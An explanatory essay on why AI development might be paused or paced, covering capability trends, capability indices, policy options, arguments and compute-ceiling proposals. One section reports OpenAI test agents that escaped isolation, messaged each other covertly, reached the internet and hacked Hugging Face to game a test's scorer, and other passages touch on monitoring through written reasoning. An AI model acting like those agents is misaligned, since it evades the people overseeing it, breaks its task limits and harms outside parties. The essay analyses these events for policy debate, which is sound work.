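# Why AI development might be deliberately stopped or slowed, and what capability level would result

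## What is being limited, and how AI capability grows

Deliberate restraint of AI development means that a developer, a government or a group of states holds AI below the capability it could otherwise reach, or delays reaching it. Examples range from a company delaying one model by a few weeks to a treaty banning large training runs worldwide. Restraint mostly concerns frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time.

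The idea has support inside the industry. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in June 2026 that the world should have the option "to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", as Scientific American reported. It wanted to give society, and research on making AI do what people intend, time to keep up. Some companies paused parts of their work later that year.

*The Closing Window*, by Barnett (2026) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), treats slowing, steering and halting AI as closely related because a government needs largely the same tools for each, to track who is training what and on which chips. The policies still affect capability over time quite differently, and knowing where capability comes from helps explain how.

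### Where capability comes from

Developers train a language model by adjusting billions of numbers inside it until it predicts text well. Training compute is the amount of arithmetic this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. Scaling means using more training compute, usually on a larger model and more data. Performance has improved so regularly with scale that researchers call the pattern "scaling laws".

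Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from a research institute that measures AI progress, reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in total. Developers achieved this by running more chips in parallel, training for longer and buying better chips. Their training costs have grown about 3.5-fold a year.

Capability also grows through algorithmic progress, in which better methods reach the same capability with less compute. The term covers more than algorithms. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* includes improvements in data quality and training technique as well as algorithms.

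AI capability also depends on inference, which means running a trained model. Since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced its o1 models, developers have built "reasoning" models that work through a long series of intermediate steps before they answer. More computation during inference can now partly substitute for more computation in training, which complicates any attempt to limit AI through training alone. Barnett notes that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Very heavy inference would still need a large cluster, which inspectors could find more easily.

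Finally, AI can speed up AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company is handing a growing share of its development work to its own models. Taken far enough, this leads to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, which then do the same. Anthropic says that it has not reached that point and that the outcome is not inevitable. There are also signs of the early stages outside Anthropic. Epoch AI found that contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, merged very-high-effort code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier. But Phil Trammell, writing for Epoch AI in July 2026, argued that even millions of automated researchers could run into a bottleneck, because somebody or something has to divide up the work, coordinate it and combine the results.

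Automated research is especially important to the case for limits because it contributes to the other sources of growth. A model that can do AI research could produce better algorithms through inference, without a large training run.

### Effective compute

Researchers often fold training compute and algorithmic progress into a single quantity:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

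Algorithmic efficiency is measured relative to a reference year, which has the value 1. Suppose a developer trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, using methods that need a third as much compute as the reference year's methods. Efficiency is then 3, and effective compute is 6 × 10^26 FLOP. The model should be about as capable as one trained with 6 × 10^26 FLOP in the reference year.

Growth rates multiply in the same way. If training compute grows 5 times a year and efficiency 3 times, effective compute grows 15 times a year. If a government froze training compute, effective compute would still grow at the rate algorithms improved.

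The formula omits compute used at inference and treats the two factors as independent, which they may not be.

### How fast algorithms improve

Barnett gives the published range for algorithmic progress as 3 to 60 times a year. Developers could match a given model with a tenth of the compute after a little over two years at the low end of that range, or after about seven months at the high end.

Several sources support the low figures, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three. Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every 8 months, which is an improvement of roughly 2.8 times a year. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed about 4 times a year. Researchers also estimated about 3 times a year from falling prices for open models, after adjusting for cheaper hardware.

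The high figure comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which examined models from 2023 to 2025 that reached some capability level with less training compute than any earlier model. A best-fit line through these models gave an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability level falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year.

The estimates differ partly because they count different things. Epoch AI's canonical estimate of about threefold a year covers 2012 to 2023 and concerns pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a mass of text. The MIRI analysis includes post-training, the later stages that turn the raw model into something useful, and it covers the years when reasoning models arrived. It also measures catch-up, meaning how efficiently a developer can match a level of capability that already exists. Followers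 have advantages that pioneers lack, such as distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of a more capable one. Some of their apparent progress may also not be real. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, tune them to benchmarks more aggressively.

Efficiency gains also depend on scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues started from an earlier estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed key innovations from small models to measure how much each had contributed. The innovations they tested accounted for less than a 10-fold gain, and others in the literature for less than another 10-fold, so the total at small scale was below 100-fold. Spread evenly over eleven years, a 22,000-fold gain is about 2.5 times a year, while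 a 100-fold gain is about 1.5 times a year.

Their scaling experiments traced much of the missing gain to innovations that help more as training compute rises. *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a summary from the same group at MIT FutureTech, says this means that what looks like algorithmic progress may come from compute scaling. If so, a limit on training compute would also slow algorithmic progress, and the simple multiplication above would overstate how fast capability grows under such a limit.

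So the right rate depends on the question. The lower estimates look like the safer starting point for judging how far the leading developer gets with a fixed amount of compute, though they largely miss recent gains in post-training. The MIRI figure is more accurate for judging how soon a smaller developer can reproduce last year's best model, once it is discounted for tuning to benchmarks. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that some of the field's fiercest debates depend on this rate, including whether automating AI research would make progress accelerate sharply.

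### Measuring the level

To talk about holding AI at a level, one needs a scale. Single benchmarks serve badly, since new models soon score near 100% on them. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this by combining many benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, introduced the method with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It works like an educational test in which different students sit different papers. Each model gets a capability C, and each benchmark gets a difficulty D and a slope α, which together predict the score:

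expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores change with capability around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks, both with a difficulty of 145.4. On the one with the shallower slope, a model with a capability of 140 should score 39% and a model at 150 should score 59%. On the steeper one, the same models should score 25% and 72%.

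The index's scale is arbitrary, so only differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the index with 166.

When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. If that relation still holds, a gain of 14 points a year means the time horizon grows about sevenfold each year.

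A single overall score doesn't show how models compare on particular kinds of work. GPT-6 Astra led the overall index in September but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 by 3 points on the software engineering version. The index also overestimates what models can do when developers train them for the tests.

Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 led a different composite index, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, in November 2026. It scored 65 points, ahead of OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra with 62 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with 60. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), Astra is the first public OpenAI model rated "high" for its ability to speed up the development of new AI. Yet when Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work, also in November, none met the standard it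 expects of an employee (Epoch AI, *Our latest work*).

Forecasters often describe capability levels beyond today's with milestones instead of index points. Two milestones from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, recur in debates about restraint. Automated Coder is the point at which AI fully automates software engineering, and Top-expert-dominating AI is the point at which AI beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Restraint might matter most between these milestones, because an AI that does all the coding could speed up progress toward the second.

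### Level, date and speed

A deliberate limit can change the highest capability level AI ever reaches, when it reaches a given level, or how fast it moves from one level to the next. People who argue about "stopping AI" often differ in which of these they mean.

A cap is a limit on compute, capability or risk that developers may not exceed while it is in force. A permanent cap on capability fixes the highest level developers may reach, while one that is lifted after five years only delays further growth. A pause is a temporary halt to work that raises frontier capability. It delays progress but need not change the final level. Pacing means controlling when developers build AI above given capability levels, mainly by changing how fast capability grows, without necessarily halting work.

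If the frontier were at 166 points on the ECI in September 2026 and rose by 14 points a year, it would reach 180 in September 2027.

| Policy from September 2026 | Speed | When the frontier reaches 180 |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 14 points a year | September 2027 |
| Cap at 170 points | 14 points a year up to 170, then none | Not while the cap is in force |
| Pause of six months | None for six months, then 14 points a year | March 2028 |
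| Pacing at half speed | 7 points a year | September 2028 |

These are illustrations, not forecasts. In the pause example, progress resumes at its old rate. In practice, chip factories would presumably keep running during the pause, and developers could then use the accumulated computing power (the "compute overhang") to recover some of the lost time.

Progress can also slow without anyone deciding to slow it. Developers can run short of chips, electricity or money, or have to wait for buildings. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. It also finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5 times a year, down from roughly 6 times in 2023. Training compute has been growing twice as fast. This gap cannot last indefinitely, because a single training run would need an ever larger share of the world's chips, but Epoch AI expects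 the main trends to continue through 2030.

Something like this has already happened to one input, pretraining compute. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* (2025), OpenAI's older pattern of releases would have required about 10^27 FLOP to pretrain GPT-5. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 chips at the start of 2025 and that such a run would have used about half of them for three months. The company needed those chips to serve customers and run experiments. It focused on reasoning instead, and GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Capability still rose, from about 138 on the ECI for GPT-4.5 to 150 for GPT-5, which was released less than six months later.

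Developers who run short of one input look for another, and they would have the same incentive under a deliberate limit on compute. The 2025 shortfall differs from such a limit because nobody chose its level or date or made further scaling depend on evidence of safety, and it eases as soon as new data centres open. A shortage and deliberate pacing could look the same on a graph, so measuring the effect of a deliberate limit requires first estimating how fast AI would have advanced without it, given the chips available.

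## Reasons to stop or slow down, and the objections to each

People who want slower AI development favor different policies depending on their reasons. A few months' delay and better security might satisfy someone who fears that thieves will steal a powerful model, while someone who thinks nobody could control superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at all cognitive tasks) may want a ban lasting decades.

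### From the 2023 letter to the 2026 essays

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, published an open letter asking developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No major developer agreed to the pause.

Two months later, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed a milder approach in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). Governments could set up a joint project, or developers could agree to limit how much frontier capability grows each year. An international agency would inspect the largest efforts, as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear facilities. They opposed stopping altogether because they thought the benefits were too large to give up. They also argued that because the cost of building AI was falling and more groups were joining in, a ban would need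 something like global surveillance and might still fail. Their yearly limit is an early version of what people now call pacing, though they didn't explain how to measure growth in capability.

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute made a stronger demand, a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. More than 50,000 people had signed the statement by the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

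On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to make pacing AI development possible. They sought this support because competition discourages any company or country from slowing alone, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported the letter as a request for help with tools to slow AI if that ever becomes necessary. Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the letter, and both their companies endorsed it.

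On 4 September, the state lawmakers who led the writing of three AI safety laws published a letter calling on AI companies to agree immediately on a pacing framework (New York State Assembly, 2026). Eight days later, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the industry must improve its models more slowly. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

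### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems. Each agent, a copy of a model working through a task with software tools, had to exploit a flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden code as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and without internet access. But they all fetched software from the same internal service, and some used it to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet.

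OpenAI let three outside researchers, from METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research, study the agents' transcripts on its premises for six days. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of the agents helped break into Hugging Face. In many of their written reasoning steps, the agents acknowledged that the attack was outside their task.

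The agents attacked Hugging Face to cheat on a test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test's 898 tasks included 198 that none of its models had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. The agents had worked out how to produce the hidden codes without solving the tasks. But they had read a public description of the test and inferred that the scorer would check how they got the codes, so they searched Hugging Face's systems for clues about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

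OpenAI's staff had chances to catch this earlier. One team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage in July did not know what it meant. A monitoring tool also raised an alert on 27 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI did not link the attack to its own agents until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

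The attack caused little damage, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned and more capable swarm could take over the entire internet, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. That is a judgement about a future model, which the attack can't confirm.

One could also blame the episode on carelessness alone. OpenAI ran the test with reduced safeguards, included tasks that may have had no solution, and missed the warnings. Better isolation might have prevented the attack with no change in capability. This objection has considerable merit, but Amodei points to milder incidents at other companies, including his own, and better monitoring is hard to build. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that spotting bad behaviour in one transcript is much easier than raising useful alarms across millions of them. The attack is good evidence that oversight lagged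 behind capability in mid-2026, but weaker evidence of how large the gap will be in a year. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, was more worried. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she called the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last.

### Safety research falls behind

Amodei and the employees argue, roughly, that if developers slowed capability, safety research could catch up. They reason that developers learn to control a model by studying it, which takes time. As AI does more of the work of building AI, new models arrive faster, but much of the work of testing and understanding them still moves at human speed. Developers therefore know less about each new model when they start to rely on it.

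Samuel Hammond, a policy analyst whose comments appear in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, wants companies to agree on "buffers", or artificial delays between models. He argues that when people did all the work, ordinary delays left months between models, which researchers used to test the last one and fix the problems they found. Automation removes those delays. Hammond also extrapolated from past release dates and got a new frontier model nearly every day by January 2027, although he doubted that such a schedule would make sense. That projection looks much too fast. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counts four Gemini 4 models from Google between mid-October and 18 November, which is fast but far from daily.

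In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, identify three separate claims in the employees' letter: companies are close to fully automating AI research, this would be seriously risky, and having the option to slow down is a good response. A reader can accept the first two and still reject the third. Fist and Khan favour preparing now, with policies that would do little harm if the risks turn out to be small.

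Amodei used to object to the third claim by asking what anyone would do with the extra time. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models were too weak to deceive people or carry out attacks, and studying their alignment (whether they do what people intend) was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He says models are now good enough to learn from, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

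His bacteria comparison can also be used to argue against him. If researchers learned little about the models of 2026 from studying those of 2023, they may learn little about superintelligence from studying today's. One of the letter's signatories at Google DeepMind similarly wrote that people can test whether an AI behaves well, but not yet whether it will keep doing so when it matters.

The best reply is that researchers can now do more with each month. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, wants to use the time to develop better ways of reading what happens inside models, give outside auditors practice, and put large numbers of AI agents to work on alignment. This makes a delay more valuable than it was in 2023, provided that developers move people and chips into that work rather than carrying on as before.

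### Whether the alarm is exaggerated

Several critics doubt that automated research will produce the explosion that the companies describe. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that automating AI research is not enough to produce superintelligence. His title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being reliable once people aim for it. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, make a related complaint about claims that AI has already reached general intelligence. They argue that people confuse high benchmark scores, which developers can often game, with real-world flexibility.

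The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa had the same doubt about Anthropic's figures. He told Scientific American that AI writing more of the company's code shows the technology is helpful, not that it has made "a great leap". His criticism is fair but limited. The amount of code a model writes is a poor measure of how fast the company's research advances, since the hard part may not be writing code.

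But these doubts apply mostly to one premise, that AI research is about to accelerate sharply. The agents in the July attack needed to be good at hacking, persistent and able to share their work, but they didn't need general intelligence. A model could become much more dangerous in that way while still failing at ordinary office tasks. The doubts are also a stronger argument against slowing down today than against the employees' request to build the tools for slowing down in case they are needed.

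### Systems beyond human understanding

On 30 November 2026 Altman and Brockman, writing for OpenAI, argued that even a perfectly aligned AI system could be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. To control something, people must be able to see what it is doing, judge whether they want that, and change it if they don't. They could do neither of the first two with a system that far ahead of them. Altman and Brockman concluded that there should be limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, which society could raise as safety methods and human abilities improve. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reported that Altman called this a high-level idea whose details will matter a lot.

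The idea of losing control to a perfectly aligned system seems contradictory. Such a system would by definition do what people want, so if they wanted to stay in control, it would explain itself and accept correction.

This objection is a good reply to the word "perfectly", but it depends on people being able to know they had such a system. They would have to trust explanations they couldn't check. Brockman says checking is already getting harder. Developers monitor models partly by reading the reasoning the models write out, and he expects more advanced models to do more of their computation without writing it down, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

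It also matters whose wishes the system follows. Exame's *Podemos perder o controle para a IA se corrida superar segurança* (2026) reported that in September Altman said AI could go very badly not only through loss of control, but also if one person or company used an extraordinarily powerful system to impose its view of the world on everyone. That danger would be worse if the system were perfectly aligned with its owner.

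Part of the disagreement is about values. Altman has said he doesn't want to be a Labrador, meaning well looked after but with no say in his own future. Someone who cares only about how well people's lives go might accept that if the care were good enough. But Altman's limit makes sense, even if alignment succeeds, to someone who thinks people should make their own decisions even when a machine would make better ones.

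### Misuse

People could misuse AI, whatever goals the AI itself might have. Some people want to cause mass harm but lack the skill, which a capable enough model could supply. If models improve faster than defences, attackers gain an advantage.

Noah Smith, the economics blogger who published Fist and Khan's essay, is most afraid of engineered viruses and points out that AI can already design viruses not found in nature. Senator Bernie Sanders cited this ability and the Hugging Face attack in August 2026 when he demanded that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta pause development. Fraud is a less dramatic danger. Ben Colman, whose company Reality Defender detects AI fakes, says that new capabilities appear in attacks on bank call centres three to six months after release. In *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won’t Slow Adoption*, he told PYMNTS that attacks spread in weeks while defenders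 wait for procurement.

Defenders can use the same models, however, and OpenAI gives cyber defence as one reason to keep building. A developer can also give defenders a head start, without slowing development, by restricting who uses a model. Anthropic did this with Mythos in the spring of 2026, when it declined to release the model publicly because it was so good at finding software flaws.

This is a strong answer in cybersecurity, because defenders can find a flaw first and repair it. It works less well in biology, because a company can send out a software patch within hours, but a vaccine needs trials and factories. The head start is also temporary, because algorithmic progress keeps making a given model cheaper to match. OpenAI expects open-source models to soon reach the abilities seen in the July attack. If the leading developers slow down, the dangerous capability appears later and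 defenders have longer to prepare. Altman said after the attack that companies might have to pace AI to give society time "to harden", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

### Stolen models

Restricting access to a model only works while the developer keeps sole control of its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. A thief with a copy can run it without the developer's monitoring and train it to stop refusing harmful requests, and the developer can't take the copy back. So a company shouldn't create a model until it can protect the weights.

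Anthropic gave this as one reason for postponing the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January. It wanted to strengthen the security around the new model's weights and improve the model's alignment. Amodei said no particular incident had caused the delay.

One objection is that this is a reason to spend more on security, which a company can do while it continues training. In practice, security and training compete for staff. Brockman said that OpenAI paused a quarter of its production engineering projects so that engineers could work on protecting its systems. In the July attack, OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to one of the company's own research clusters, so a developer now also has to guard its systems against the models it is testing, as well as outside thieves.

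Compared with the other reasons, this one supports a fairly short delay with a clear end, since it no longer applies once the company can protect the weights.

### Time for institutions and workers

Amodei argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions move slowly compared with AI. In four years, AI models went from barely writing a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies, and legislatures rarely work that fast. Küsters gives the example of the European Union's AI Act, which exempts testing done before a product reaches the market, so the Hugging Face attack probably falls outside its rules on reporting incidents.

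Labour markets adjust slowly too. Workers need time to retrain, and governments need time to decide how to support those who lose their jobs. Many changes that a country could manage over twenty years would be painful if they happened in three.

But slowing frontier AI development may do little for workers in the near term. Maya Mikhailov, who runs Savvi AI, told PYMNTS that most business customers aren't using the most advanced models and will keep adopting AI whether or not better ones appear. If she is right, jobs would keep changing for years even if developers stopped tomorrow. Governments might also waste the time a slowdown gives them. President Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" within three days of Amodei's September essay, according to *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express.

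A slowdown still limits how much further change is added to what existing models will cause, and it makes a retrained worker's new job more likely to last. But it is hard to know when to end the slowdown, because nobody can say when institutions have had enough time, whereas a company can test its security.

### Benefits that arrive late

All these reasons must be weighed against what people lose by waiting. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If he is even partly right, faster progress would save some people who would die during a slowdown.

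Supporters of pacing answer that they are asking for much less than their opponents think. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, says that he and most of the signatories he knows have in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's. They want to prevent a sudden acceleration from automated research. Medicine would then still advance faster than it does now, though more slowly than it could.

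Others point out that existing models would remain available, and that few customers use them fully. This helps only if those models are good enough. A cure that depends on a more capable model would still come later.

Thomas argues that caution only postpones AI's benefits, whereas a catastrophe would end them. This is a strong argument for humanity as a whole, but someone who is seriously ill now could die before a delayed cure arrives. Whether a delay is worthwhile therefore depends partly on how much weight one gives to people alive today relative to later generations, and on how much the delay would reduce the risk.

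### Who gains from a slowdown

Many critics suspect the companies' motives. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that regulation imposes costs that Anthropic can easily afford and a new company can't, so a policy presented as caution would protect the leading firms. The magazine also questions whether the evaluators Amodei wants to place inside companies are independent. It says METR gets part of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. METR says it took no payment from OpenAI for the July investigation.

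Economists call this problem regulatory capture. Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought rules that would bankrupt them. The New Indian Express answered by citing a paper by the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries generally acquire regulation for their own benefit.

Mikhailov describes a more direct financial motive. Training frontier models costs billions, so selling the models that companies already have, instead of training new ones, would improve their margins before they go public. New rules could also hurt the open-weight and Chinese models that undercut their prices. Anthropic's timing has also raised suspicion, because it called for an option to slow down in June, days after it confidentially filed to go public.

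The critics disagree about what the companies want. Mikhailov thinks the companies would profit from slowing down, while Giansiracusa doubts that Amodei intends to slow down at all. Both could be partly right, since a company might want its competitors to slow down while it carries on.

A bad motive doesn't make an argument false, and many people with no shares in Anthropic want stricter limits than Amodei does. But motives matter when the evidence comes from the companies themselves, as much of it does. OpenAI says that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", and outsiders can't easily check how much the pause set the company back. The employees' letter also calls for some caution. In a count that Mowshowitz reprinted, the signatories from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google made up about 4% of the three companies' staff, and about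 half of them came from Anthropic.

Regulatory capture is better judged by a rule's design than by its supporters' motives. OpenAI's 2023 proposal would have exempted companies and open-source projects from licences and audits below a high capability threshold. This would have protected most start-ups, but not a cheaper rival close to the frontier. The charge of capture is strongest for such rivals, which is why critics watch what the companies say about open models. Anthropic says it has never sought a ban on open-weight models, though it wants a crackdown on large-scale distillation (Willison, 2026).

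### Whether slowing is enough

Some of the most worried critics think Amodei asks for far too little. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues set out MIRI's case for an international halt that could last decades. They argue that nobody can read a model's goals from its weights or edit them by hand. Developers already fail at easier problems, such as stopping models from cheating on tasks or lying to users. With superintelligence, a failure could leave people unable to try again. They conclude that developers are not on course to solve alignment in time, and that governments should prevent superintelligence until somebody has solved it.

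They consider even a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable and note that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely. They also cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task. The survey shows the worry is common among researchers, but these probabilities are guesses about something that has never happened.

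Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a halt would give up useful capabilities and the American lead in AI, expose sensitive information to inspectors, hurt industry and financial markets, and create some new opportunities for authoritarian power.

Nate Soares, also of MIRI, complained that the employees understated the danger in their letter by writing that a better future is "not guaranteed". He compared this to engineers who disagree about whether a bridge has a small or a very large chance of collapsing and then announce that it could help create better commutes. Mowshowitz thought the vagueness was deliberate and worth it, because it let people with quite different views of the risk sign the same request.

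Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill to outlaw superintelligence permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). The October 2025 statement instead calls for a ban that would end once there was "broad scientific consensus" on safety and strong public support.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, answers that stopping is "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states might build AI first and that its benefits are great, and he believes developers can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. A halt that included everyone would address the concern about authoritarian states, so Mowshowitz asks whether Amodei would support an indefinite pause if all the relevant countries joined. Mowshowitz also criticizes Amodei for not explaining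 why he believes safe development is possible.

The two sides disagree about the burden of proof. Amodei would let development continue, more slowly, unless the evidence shows that it can't be made safe, while MIRI and the signatories of the 2025 statement would forbid superintelligence until the evidence shows that it can be made safe. Scientists may never reach a consensus, though, on the safety of something that nobody is allowed to build. One OpenAI employee who signed the July letter promised to fight a pause that never ends because no developer can meet the conditions for lifting it.

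## Limits on computing power and on AI used for research

Many proposals for slowing AI limit what goes into its development, either computing power or the AI models that help with research, because inspectors have to be able to check whatever is limited. Capability is hard to check in advance, since nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it finishes training. Chips are easier to check because they are expensive physical objects and a frontier training run needs thousands of them.

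### Ceilings on compute

A compute ceiling bans training runs above a fixed number of FLOP. Scher and colleagues built MIRI's draft agreement around one. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023) proposes a ceiling a thousand times higher than the draft agreement's.

The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 also contain compute thresholds, which *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) gives as 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP respectively. These thresholds trigger extra legal duties rather than cap compute, so a developer that crosses one may continue training.

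| Training compute | What applies above this level | Where the rule appears |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | The developer needs approval, and inspectors monitor the run | MIRI's draft agreement |
| 10^23 FLOP | Ban on post-training runs, including any further training of existing models | MIRI's draft agreement |
| 10^24 FLOP | Ban on all training runs | MIRI's draft agreement |
| 10^25 FLOP | Extra legal duties | EU AI Act |
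| 10^25 FLOP | The developer must register the run with a US agency | Aguirre's proposal |
| 10^26 FLOP | Extra legal duties | California's SB 53 |
| 10^27 FLOP | Ban on all training runs | Aguirre's proposal |

Setting a limit on computing power at the wrong level does more harm when the limit is a ban than when it is a threshold for legal requirements. A threshold that is too low gives some developers needless paperwork. A ban that starts too low stops useful models, and one that starts too high may let a dangerous model through.

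Developers have already trained models above MIRI's ceiling. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. People could keep using such models, because the draft allows inference on existing AI, but nobody could train another one at that scale. The draft sets a low ceiling because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and it describes its numbers as best guesses.

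Aguirre's ceiling would allow a training run about as large as the one OpenAI decided against in 2025. He accepts that it might still permit some powerful and dangerous systems, but thinks it would probably prevent runaway superintelligence. In Keep the Future Human, he argues that limits can be enforced only if they are hard and unambiguous. He thinks it is nearly impossible to limit the capabilities of unpredictable software all over the world, and much easier to control compute.

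### What counts toward the ceiling

A ceiling on computing power needs a clear method of counting operations. Chips can do arithmetic at different levels of precision, so a developer might try to lower its total by switching number formats. MIRI's draft prevents this by counting either the actual operations or their equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher. It also defines a training run as any process that adjusts a model's parameters, so reinforcement learning and fine-tuning count but prompting doesn't.

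Under Aguirre's rules in the *Appendixes* to Keep the Future Human, a fine-tuned model's compute total includes the compute used to train the model it started from, and a distilled model's total includes the compute used to train its teacher. If a developer trains a large model with 8 × 10^26 FLOP and then trains a small one on its outputs with another 3 × 10^26, the small model's total is 1.1 × 10^27. This is over the ceiling, although the small model's own training used less than a third of that total. Without this rule, developers could use distillation to give a small model the benefits of a large run without counting the large run's compute.

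The method also has weaknesses. It doesn't count training attempts that people discard, and it stops counting wherever a human has made a "significant change" to the input. Developers and regulators could argue for years about what is significant. An inspector would also need records of where each model and its data came from, which is much more information than a measurement of computing power.

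Aguirre would also limit inference to 10^20 FLOP per second for any one AI system. That is roughly the capacity of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and a system running at that speed would perform 10^27 operations in about 116 days. His definition of a system includes connected models and other software, so the 1,200 agents that exchanged messages in July would presumably count as one system.

MIRI's draft focuses on training, which Scher and colleagues say is enough only if governments act before anyone trains a model that could cause a catastrophe or automate much of AI development. After anyone trains such a model, they say, governments would also need more invasive controls on inference. Models that could automate much of AI development seem much closer than when the draft was written in 2025, because developers now use their own models to do a large share of their research. This is a good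 reason to prefer Aguirre's pair of limits, even for someone who thinks his figures are too high.

### Inspecting the chips

Inspectors can't see a running total of FLOP from outside a building, so MIRI's draft would also require any cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals. At top speed, which real training runs don't reach, they perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second and would take two years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

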